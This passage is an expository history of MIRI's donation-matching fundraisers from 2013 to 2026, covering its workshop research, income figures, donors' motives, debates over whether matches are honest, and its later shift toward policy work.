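One donor's behaviour suggests that matching influenced where people gave. After MIRI reached its cap, Muehlhauser told anyone undecided between MIRI and CFAR to choose CFAR, whose own drive was lagging. A reader had noticed that CFAR's total was only about $8,000 when MIRI's was close to $250,000. Another reader, who normally gave only to MIRI, then gave $1,000 to CFAR instead, partly because MIRI's match was full and partly because of what Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had written on Facebook.

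### The workshops from July to December

In the announcement, MIRI reported three workshops since the summer drive opened, and talks by Yudkowsky at MIT and Christiano at Harvard. The four new papers it listed were about progress in algorithms, the selection of embryos for intelligence, races to build AI, and predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. None was about the mathematics of Friendly AI. MIRI also listed nine analyses on its blog and 14 interviews with experts. Most of this was closer to the strategy research MIRI had set aside for the year than to the mathematics it had chosen.

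Most of the mathematical work took place in week-long workshops. The eight people at the July workshop worked on the Löbian obstacle and on logical omniscience, the unrealistic assumption in standard probability theory that a reasoner knows everything that follows logically from its beliefs. MIRI judged that they made less progress per day than the April group had.

The 11 participants in the September workshop worked on decision theory. They extended LaVictoire's work on cooperation and made some progress in formalising updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it observed anything. They also devised new test cases, including a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original problem, a reliable predictor has put a large sum in one box only if it predicted that you would leave a second box alone.

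In November, 11 people met at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford for MIRI's first workshop outside Berkeley. They returned to the subjects of the July meeting, and 13 people continued the work in Berkeley in December. The seven short papers in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) came out of this work and research that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done between workshops.

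Two of the reports concern how far an agent can trust its successors. Fallenstein constructed an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent. Agents that get around the Löbian obstacle by using weaker and weaker systems therefore need never run out of them. However, consistency only guarantees that the next system proves no contradiction, not that everything it proves is true.

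An agent that trusts its successors too little cannot build them. Yudkowsky's report, "The Procrastination Paradox", describes the opposite danger, that an agent may trust its successors so much that it never achieves its goal. Its example is an agent whose only goal is for somebody to press a certain button eventually. Each day the agent can press the button or leave the job to its successor. If it trusts its successor completely, it can conclude that the button will get pressed later and do nothing today. The successor reasons the same way about the next one, and nobody ever presses the button.

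The December workshop began on the 14th, and MIRI announced the reports from it on the 31st, after the match was full, so they cannot have influenced the drive. Donors who gave because of the mathematics were responding to the results from the spring or to the promise of more. On LessWrong, one man who gave $10,000, but had given too much in earlier years to qualify for the threefold rate, praised the workshops and cited the paper on probabilistic logic as an example.

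MIRI promised to spend the new money on hiring researchers from the workshops, holding more workshops, describing more open problems, and some strategy research. It had already changed how it described the problems, because the paper on tiling agents had taken about two months of its researchers' time. Yudkowsky now explained problems quickly in a Facebook group, and Robby Bensinger and others turned his explanations into LessWrong posts. When a reader asked in disbelief whether MIRI was using Facebook for this, MIRI answered that Yudkowsky's time was the bottleneck.

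### Muehlhauser's verdict on the year

In his review of the year's research for MIRI, Muehlhauser estimated that it had made about as much public progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in 2000 through 2012 combined. For the earlier years he counted a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory, and three "somewhat technical" papers. For 2013 he counted five papers and the seven reports. He left out most of the work on updateless decision theory, which outsiders had largely developed on LessWrong.

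Muehlhauser's comparison covered only public research. He added that if unpublished research were included, Yudkowsky alone had done far more before 2013 than MIRI and its workshops did in that year. The increase did not surprise him, since MIRI had never before concentrated on producing research for others to read. His comparison is therefore good evidence that the new strategy led MIRI to write up more results, but not that it sped up the research.

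The workshops reached new people. Over the year 35 researchers took part, and MIRI received 227 serious applications after opening an application form in June. It considered 60 of the applicants promising, and 23 of those attended a workshop in 2013. About half of the 23 had previously had little or no contact with MIRI. The November 2012 pilot was less informative about the workshops' reach, because its participants already knew the institute well. MIRI also expected to hire two participants in the first half of 2014, and it needed them because Yudkowsky was the only researcher among its five full-time staff at the end of 2013.

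But the participants were almost all under 30 and had published little. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics, and three held a university post of assistant professor or above. Muehlhauser wanted more experienced people, who would know related results and how to write for academic journals. He was also disappointed that the workshops had not led to more independent research by participants.

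His explanation weakens one of the arguments for choosing mathematics. In April MIRI had hoped that mathematicians would work on its problems without sharing its worries. Muehlhauser still thought they could, and he had found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described. But the people who contributed most thought about the problems as part of Friendly AI. Others, he said, could work all day on something that looked very similar but had no value for Friendly AI. Top researchers also often told him that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough to be worth the effort of understanding.

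### Income and the donors' reasons

Muehlhauser measured MIRI's income from March 2013 to February 2014, because gifts to a winter drive often arrive as late as February. MIRI gave these approximate figures:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals and employers' matching gifts | $690,000 |
| Goods or services from Investling | $89,000 |
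| Schemes such as a MIRI credit card | $5,000 |
| Grants, apart from Google Grants | $0 |

The sum is $1,659,000, and more than half of it came from three men. McCaleb had created Ripple and the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox. MIRI (2014) called his gift the largest in its history at the then-current exchange rate, and expected the gift and the winter drive together to pay for the start of a full-time research team. MIRI now held more XRP than it thought prudent and offered to sell some to its supporters. By late March it had sold about a quarter of its XRP for around $227,000. The valuation of $525,000 therefore looks cautious, although the price could still have fallen before MIRI sold the rest.

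Muehlhauser estimated that funding had grown by about 75% compared with 2012. Most of that growth came from McCaleb's gift. Without it, growth would have been 15 to 20% by the same figures. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the comparison was rough, because in 2012 some supporters bought tickets to the Singularity Summit instead of donating, and some donations were for the rationality training that later moved to CFAR.

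MIRI also asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they had done so. About 35 people replied. Almost all considered MIRI's mission very important, and about half also mentioned being excited about the technical research and its results. This makes it unlikely that the turn to mathematics put off MIRI's larger donors in general. The survey cannot show that the shift increased their gifts, because MIRI heard only from people who had given, not from those who had stopped giving or had moved to CFAR. The respondents were also answering an organisation they liked, and a donor who was excited about the research might have given the same amount without it.

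At least 25 of the 35 donors had first found MIRI through Yudkowsky's writing for a general audience, 21 of them through his posts on LessWrong or the blog Overcoming Bias and four through his Harry Potter story. Muehlhauser reported that it was still very hard to win donors who had not spent a long time with such ideas.

In January 2014 MIRI published one donor's account as *Donor Story #1*. Discussions on LessWrong had convinced the donor, who then looked at MIRI's papers mainly as a check. Even after four months of reflection, the donor kept putting off a decision because of work and leisure, and wrote that the deadline of the summer match "finally forced my hand".

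## Summer 2014: hired researchers and the last summer match

MIRI announced its next summer drive on 21 July 2014. Jaan Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall offered to match every gift one for one until 15 August, up to a total of $200,000. The cap was the same as the previous summer's, but supporters had less than four weeks to reach it, and new large donors got no special rate. MIRI (2014) counted 116 donors on the appeal's page. They reached the cap on the last day, and MIRI's *2014 Summer Matching Challenge Completed!* (2014) put the total at more than $400,000, including the match.

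A few days before the deadline, the drive was still less than half complete. A reader on LessWrong complained about this, and about MIRI waiting until the final week to post there. MIRI explained, much as it had in 2013, that it announced the drive in one place at a time to learn where donors heard about it. Another reader had seen the progress bar at about $80,000 from 99 donors, and later saw it at about $190,000 from 104. The first 99 had given an average of about $800 each. The next $110,000, more than half of what supporters had to raise, came in while the number of donors rose by only five. Some of it may have come from earlier donors giving again, or from employers' matching gifts and monthly pledges, which MIRI also counted. Even so, the drive would probably have failed without a handful of people.

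Jed McCaleb, who had given MIRI its largest gift the winter before, launched a new cryptocurrency called Stellar during the drive. MIRI accepted donations in it and by 15 August had received more than 850,000 stellars from over 3,000 accounts. It did not count them towards the match, and warned that their market value was unstable. Earlier, after one reader sent MIRI about $500 in XRP, another pointed out that XRP had lost three quarters of its value since McCaleb's gift. The first reader then gave a further $500 in dollars.

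### From workshops to staff

In 2013 MIRI had mostly told donors what visitors achieved at its workshops. In summer 2014 it reported that it had hired two workshop participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, as full-time researchers. They had written or co-written four papers and reports since March, and were travelling to present their work at the Vienna Summer of Logic and two AI conferences. MIRI also listed 11 new technical reports, but seven were the short ones from the December 2013 workshop. Muehlhauser later counted those seven as work of 2013, which leaves four for the first half of 2014.

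MIRI held one workshop in 2014, down from five in 2013. Muehlhauser wrote in June, in *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), that this was mainly because newcomers needed better tutorials and more time with the problems before they could do original work. MIRI therefore planned to hold workshops mainly for "veterans" who had long followed the research, and to invite individual researchers for a few days to work on problems they already knew. For newcomers, it planned an overview of its research agenda and tutorials in several cities. It also planned a book of Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts for them, because the people who had contributed most had read those posts.

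MIRI also paid for local MIRIx groups, where mathematicians and computer scientists met to study the agenda. There were eight groups by July 2014 and 14 by the following spring, and about 85 people had attended at least one meeting. One graduate student who gave to the summer drive said the gift more than repaid MIRI for the lunch it had reimbursed at MIRIx Tel Aviv.

Muehlhauser wrote in the plan that MIRI had "tested and validated" its new focus. He cited research progress in many areas, the success of other organisations' outreach, and reports that AI researchers were starting to ask what they could work on. But MIRI had judged its own progress, and the difficulty newcomers had was evidence against part of the original strategy, because in April 2013 MIRI had hoped that a precisely stated problem would be enough to get mathematicians started.

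### A year below its goal

The June plan set a "stretch" goal of raising $1.7 million in 2014. In his review of the year for MIRI, Muehlhauser reported contributions of $1,237,557. The largest sources were approximately as follows:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Summer match, including $200,000 from the matching donors | $400,000 |
| Winter match, including $100,000 from the Thiel Foundation | $200,000 |
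| Silicon Valley Gives, a one-day fundraiser in May | $175,000 |
| Thiel Foundation, apart from the match | $150,000 |
| Jed McCaleb, in XRP | $105,000 |

The summer drive brought in about a third of the year's contributions. Excluding McCaleb's large gifts in both years, MIRI's fundraising grew slightly from 2013 to 2014. Much of the growth in new donors came from small gifts made through Silicon Valley Gives, which also brought in about $63,000 in prizes and matching funds from people who would not normally have given to MIRI.

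Muehlhauser said that soon after setting the goal, MIRI had decided to focus on recruiting instead of fundraising, and he thought this was the right choice. The results partly support him. MIRI had one full-time technical researcher at the start of 2014 and four by the spring of 2015, and about 25 promising people had confirmed that they could attend an introductory workshop that summer. But he also admitted that the research programme had grown less than he intended, mostly because MIRI had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. Raising more money might have eased that shortage and so helped recruiting.

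### Whether the matching donors would have kept their money

In the summer announcement, MIRI invited readers to "double your impact". It did not say what Tallinn, Evans and Schwall would do with any money that supporters did not match, though the value of the match depended on that.

MIRI came close to settling the matter a year later, when it dropped the summer match. *Grants and fundraisers*, published on 1 July 2015, said that in MIRI's earlier drives large donors had made their pledges "conditional upon your support". In the next paragraph, MIRI wrote that most of its large donors were "happy to donate regardless of whether we raise matching funds". It noted that GiveWell and Ben Kuhn, who wrote about effective altruism, had expressed scepticism about matching. It also thought that matches drew attention to the dealings between small and large donors and away from the projects the money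 could fund.

GiveWell's objection was mainly about honesty. Holden Karnofsky, who later questioned MIRI about its strategy, explained it in a December 2011 GiveWell post, *Why you shouldn't let "donation matching" affect your giving*. GiveWell knew of donors planning six-figure gifts who would almost certainly have agreed to call them matches. Karnofsky called such matches illusory because the donors were going to give anyway, and he guessed that most matches were like this. He allowed that some were genuine. A funder might pay part of a project's cost only if others covered the rest, because the project needed the whole sum. Or a funder might make a gift conditional to influence where others gave. Karnofsky disliked this second kind too, because donors who respond to it encourage funders to turn unconditional gifts into conditional ones.

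One of the people who replied, Guy Srinivasan, had helped to fund a match for the Singularity Institute that year. He had said he would spend any unmatched part of his pledge on a party, so that donors would know their gifts made a difference. He admitted that this felt a little like extortion. Karnofsky agreed, and said he preferred to commit to ignoring such offers. If enough donors did the same, Srinivasan would have no reason to threaten the party and might as well give the money unconditionally. Karnofsky noted the resemblance to Newcomb's problem, which MIRI's researchers studied.

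The summer 2014 match was probably closer to an illusory match than to Srinivasan's. MIRI said only that "most" of its large donors would give regardless, and did not name them, so one of the three may have meant to keep unmatched money. But Soares (2015), by then MIRI's executive director, wrote when announcing the 2015 drive that the donors who would normally have provided matching funds were giving to it directly. Evans and Schwall were also among the donors MIRI thanked for gifts of around $5,000 or more to its December 2025 drive. Donors who have supported MIRI for so long are unlikely to have made their 2014 gifts depend on how much others gave.

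The winter 2014 drive gave donors a better idea of what their gifts would change. Thiel promised $250,000, and MIRI could have advertised a match of that size, as it had the year before. Instead, MIRI (2014) presented only the conditional $100,000 as a match, and 83 donors claimed all of it. Muehlhauser also offered to call donors who wanted to discuss whether MIRI was a better use of their money than other charities.

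Conditional matching money may still do good if it goes unmatched, as Jeff Kaufman, a donor to CFAR, argued in *The counterfactual validity of donation matching*. A funder who wants to do as much good as possible will spend the unmatched money on something else that seems about as valuable. A small donor who shares the funder's values therefore gains little by directing it to one charity instead of another. Kaufman still honored the condition on his own pledge. CFAR's winter 2014 drive fell slightly short, so he planned to pay only the corresponding share and put the rest into his savings.

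Matching can also lead to double counting. Supporters in summer 2014 could believe that their $200,000 had brought MIRI $400,000, and the matching donors could believe the same about theirs. The two groups would then claim credit for $800,000 in total, twice what MIRI received. This does no harm if they would otherwise have spent the money on themselves. But if both groups had meant to give to a charity they considered somewhat better, and each switched to MIRI to move the other's money, both would have ended up with a result they liked less.

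### What can be said for matching

When MIRI gave up matching fundraisers, it wrote that it had had a lot of success with them, that they excited donors, and that the deadline created urgency. The donor whose story MIRI published in January 2014 had put off giving for months until a deadline came.

In a January 2015 review of research on matching, Kuhn found seven field experiments, only two of which raised no serious concerns, and estimated with high uncertainty that a match increases what other people give by around 20%. If that held for MIRI in summer 2014, the match accounted for about $33,000 of the $200,000 that supporters gave. A match could have this effect even if the large donors would have given anyway, as long as supporters believed otherwise, which is why GiveWell thought such matches dishonest. The estimate is a weak guide to MIRI because most of the experiments used letters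 to large mailing lists, whereas MIRI's supporters often knew one another and discussed their gifts online.

Kuhn advised large donors to consider other ways of using a gift to attract more, such as announcing it at the start as seed money or using it to cover a charity's overheads. His small survey, described in *Results from a survey of people's views on donation matching*, suggested that an unconditional gift with a challenge to others to follow works about as well as a match. That approach would have suited MIRI, whose large donors were willing to give first.

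Others defended matching on different grounds. Vipul Naik, replying to Karnofsky, argued that a funder who offers a genuine match pays for whatever influence it has, and that small donors benefit because the funder has already examined the charity. In *Participating in Donation Matching* (2016), Kaufman wrote that most people do not care whether a match is strictly conditional, and that they like being asked to join in something usually solitary. He thought individuals could take part if they answered honestly when asked.

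GiveWell eventually accepted matching. In 2019 four donors offered $250,000 to match gifts from people who heard its podcast advertisements, and gifts from 740 new donors used all of it. GiveWell (2020) then announced regular matches, for which it would look at each funder's giving history, ask for money the funder would not otherwise have given, and return whatever it could not match. It expected this to become harder over time, because funders might hold back gifts while waiting for a match to support. MIRI would have found such checks difficult, because it had been running matches for years and the same donors had funded several of them.

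### The unmatched drive of 2015

In place of a match, Soares described what MIRI could do at each of five levels of funding. With $250,000 it could hire one to three more researchers, and with $500,000 it could expand to ten over the year. The higher targets were $1.5 million, $3 million and $6 million, and the highest would pay for a second research team with a different approach. The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any previous MIRI fundraiser. This was over 50% more than the summer 2014 drive had raised with its match, and it came from more than twice as many donors.

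So MIRI could clearly raise money without matching, but the comparison shows little about what a match would have added in 2015. Public interest in AI safety had grown greatly within a year. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had appeared, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had warned about advanced AI, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research on making it safe. MIRI won $299,310 of that money just before the drive. It also changed its appeal by setting targets and publishing new explanations of its work throughout the drive, which it had planned to run for five weeks. Any of these changes could have attracted donors who would have ignored the 2014 appeal.

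Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief operating officer, called the new format a success in *2015 in review* (2016). A second unmatched drive that winter raised $328,148, and contributions for 2015 rose 28% to $1,584,109. New funders, including one anonymous donor who gave $219,000, accounted for the increase. Thiel stopped giving that year. With the extra money, MIRI doubled its research team to six and began paying researchers at other institutions. It also resumed workshops, holding six that summer, and ran a three-week programme for new researchers.

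### An outside judgement of the mathematics

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose executive director was Karnofsky, reviewed MIRI's work. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months and had its own technical advisers and eight outside academics assess them. The advisers included Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who had doubted MIRI's approach in the October 2013 conversation, but also Paul Christiano, who had worked with MIRI since its pilot workshop. Daniel Dewey, a staff member, spent about 100 hours on the research agenda.

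Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, with less confidence, that its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research it might fund. It compared the five results, taken together, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. Reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", except for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that dealt partly with the Löbian obstacle. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, deep learning underlies the leading AI systems, which strengthens this objection.

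Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress, so their reaction could not show whether it had. Logical induction, the newest of the five and in MIRI's view better than its older work, was still unpublished and got no outside review. Christiano, who had thought about these subjects longest, was the most optimistic of the advisers. This may be because he understood the work better, or because people who like such work stay with it longer.

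Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite what it called "strong reservations" about the research. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the smaller grant because it thought its own assessment might be wrong, wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in explaining why it is hard to give an AI the right values. The grant was larger than the summer 2014 drive, but much of the case for it did not depend on the mathematics that MIRI had been asking donors to support since 2013.

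### Back to outreach and matching

MIRI continued its technical research for several more years. In 2023 it changed its strategy, and at the start of 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, though in 2013 it had left outreach largely to others. It now considered it very unlikely that researchers would learn to control smarter-than-human AI in time, and wanted governments to agree to halt its development. In 2025 it concentrated on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares. By December of that year it had one team for communications and another for AI governance, and did only a small amount of technical research on making AI safe. In the autumn of 2026 MIRI was publishing policy memos and had started a news channel about AI.

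MIRI never entirely stopped using matches. It joined a matching challenge run by others and reached the $300,000 limit (MIRI 2017), and it took part in one funded by professional poker players (MIRI 2018). After 2019 it ran no fundraisers for six years. It had planned one for 2024, but found that it already had just over two years of reserves (MIRI 2024).

The drive of December 2025 had a $6 million goal and a one-for-one match of up to $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, much of whose money comes from Tallinn. This time MIRI stated plainly that it would get the grant only to the extent that other donors matched it. It is less certain that the grant was additional to what the fund would have given anyway. The fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes such pledges as another way of giving some or all of the money it would have given as an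 ordinary grant. Karnofsky had warned about that in 2011. The fund used matching to bring in a wider range of donors and to let their decisions partly determine how much a charity receives.

Donations came slowly at first and sped up at the end. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) gives a final count of $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, including $582,427 that arrived on 31 December. By those figures, donors had given about $1.22 million before the last day. Roughly $380,000 of the match was still unclaimed that morning, so the last-day gifts brought in matching money that MIRI would otherwise have lost.

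With the match, the drive raised $3.4 million, a little over half its goal. In January an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to make up the rest. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose fortune had also funded Open Philanthropy, gave $10 million. Kaufman had described how a funder who covers whatever remains of a charity's goal can cancel the effect of smaller gifts. Nobody has said whether the anonymous donor would have given more if other donors had given less.
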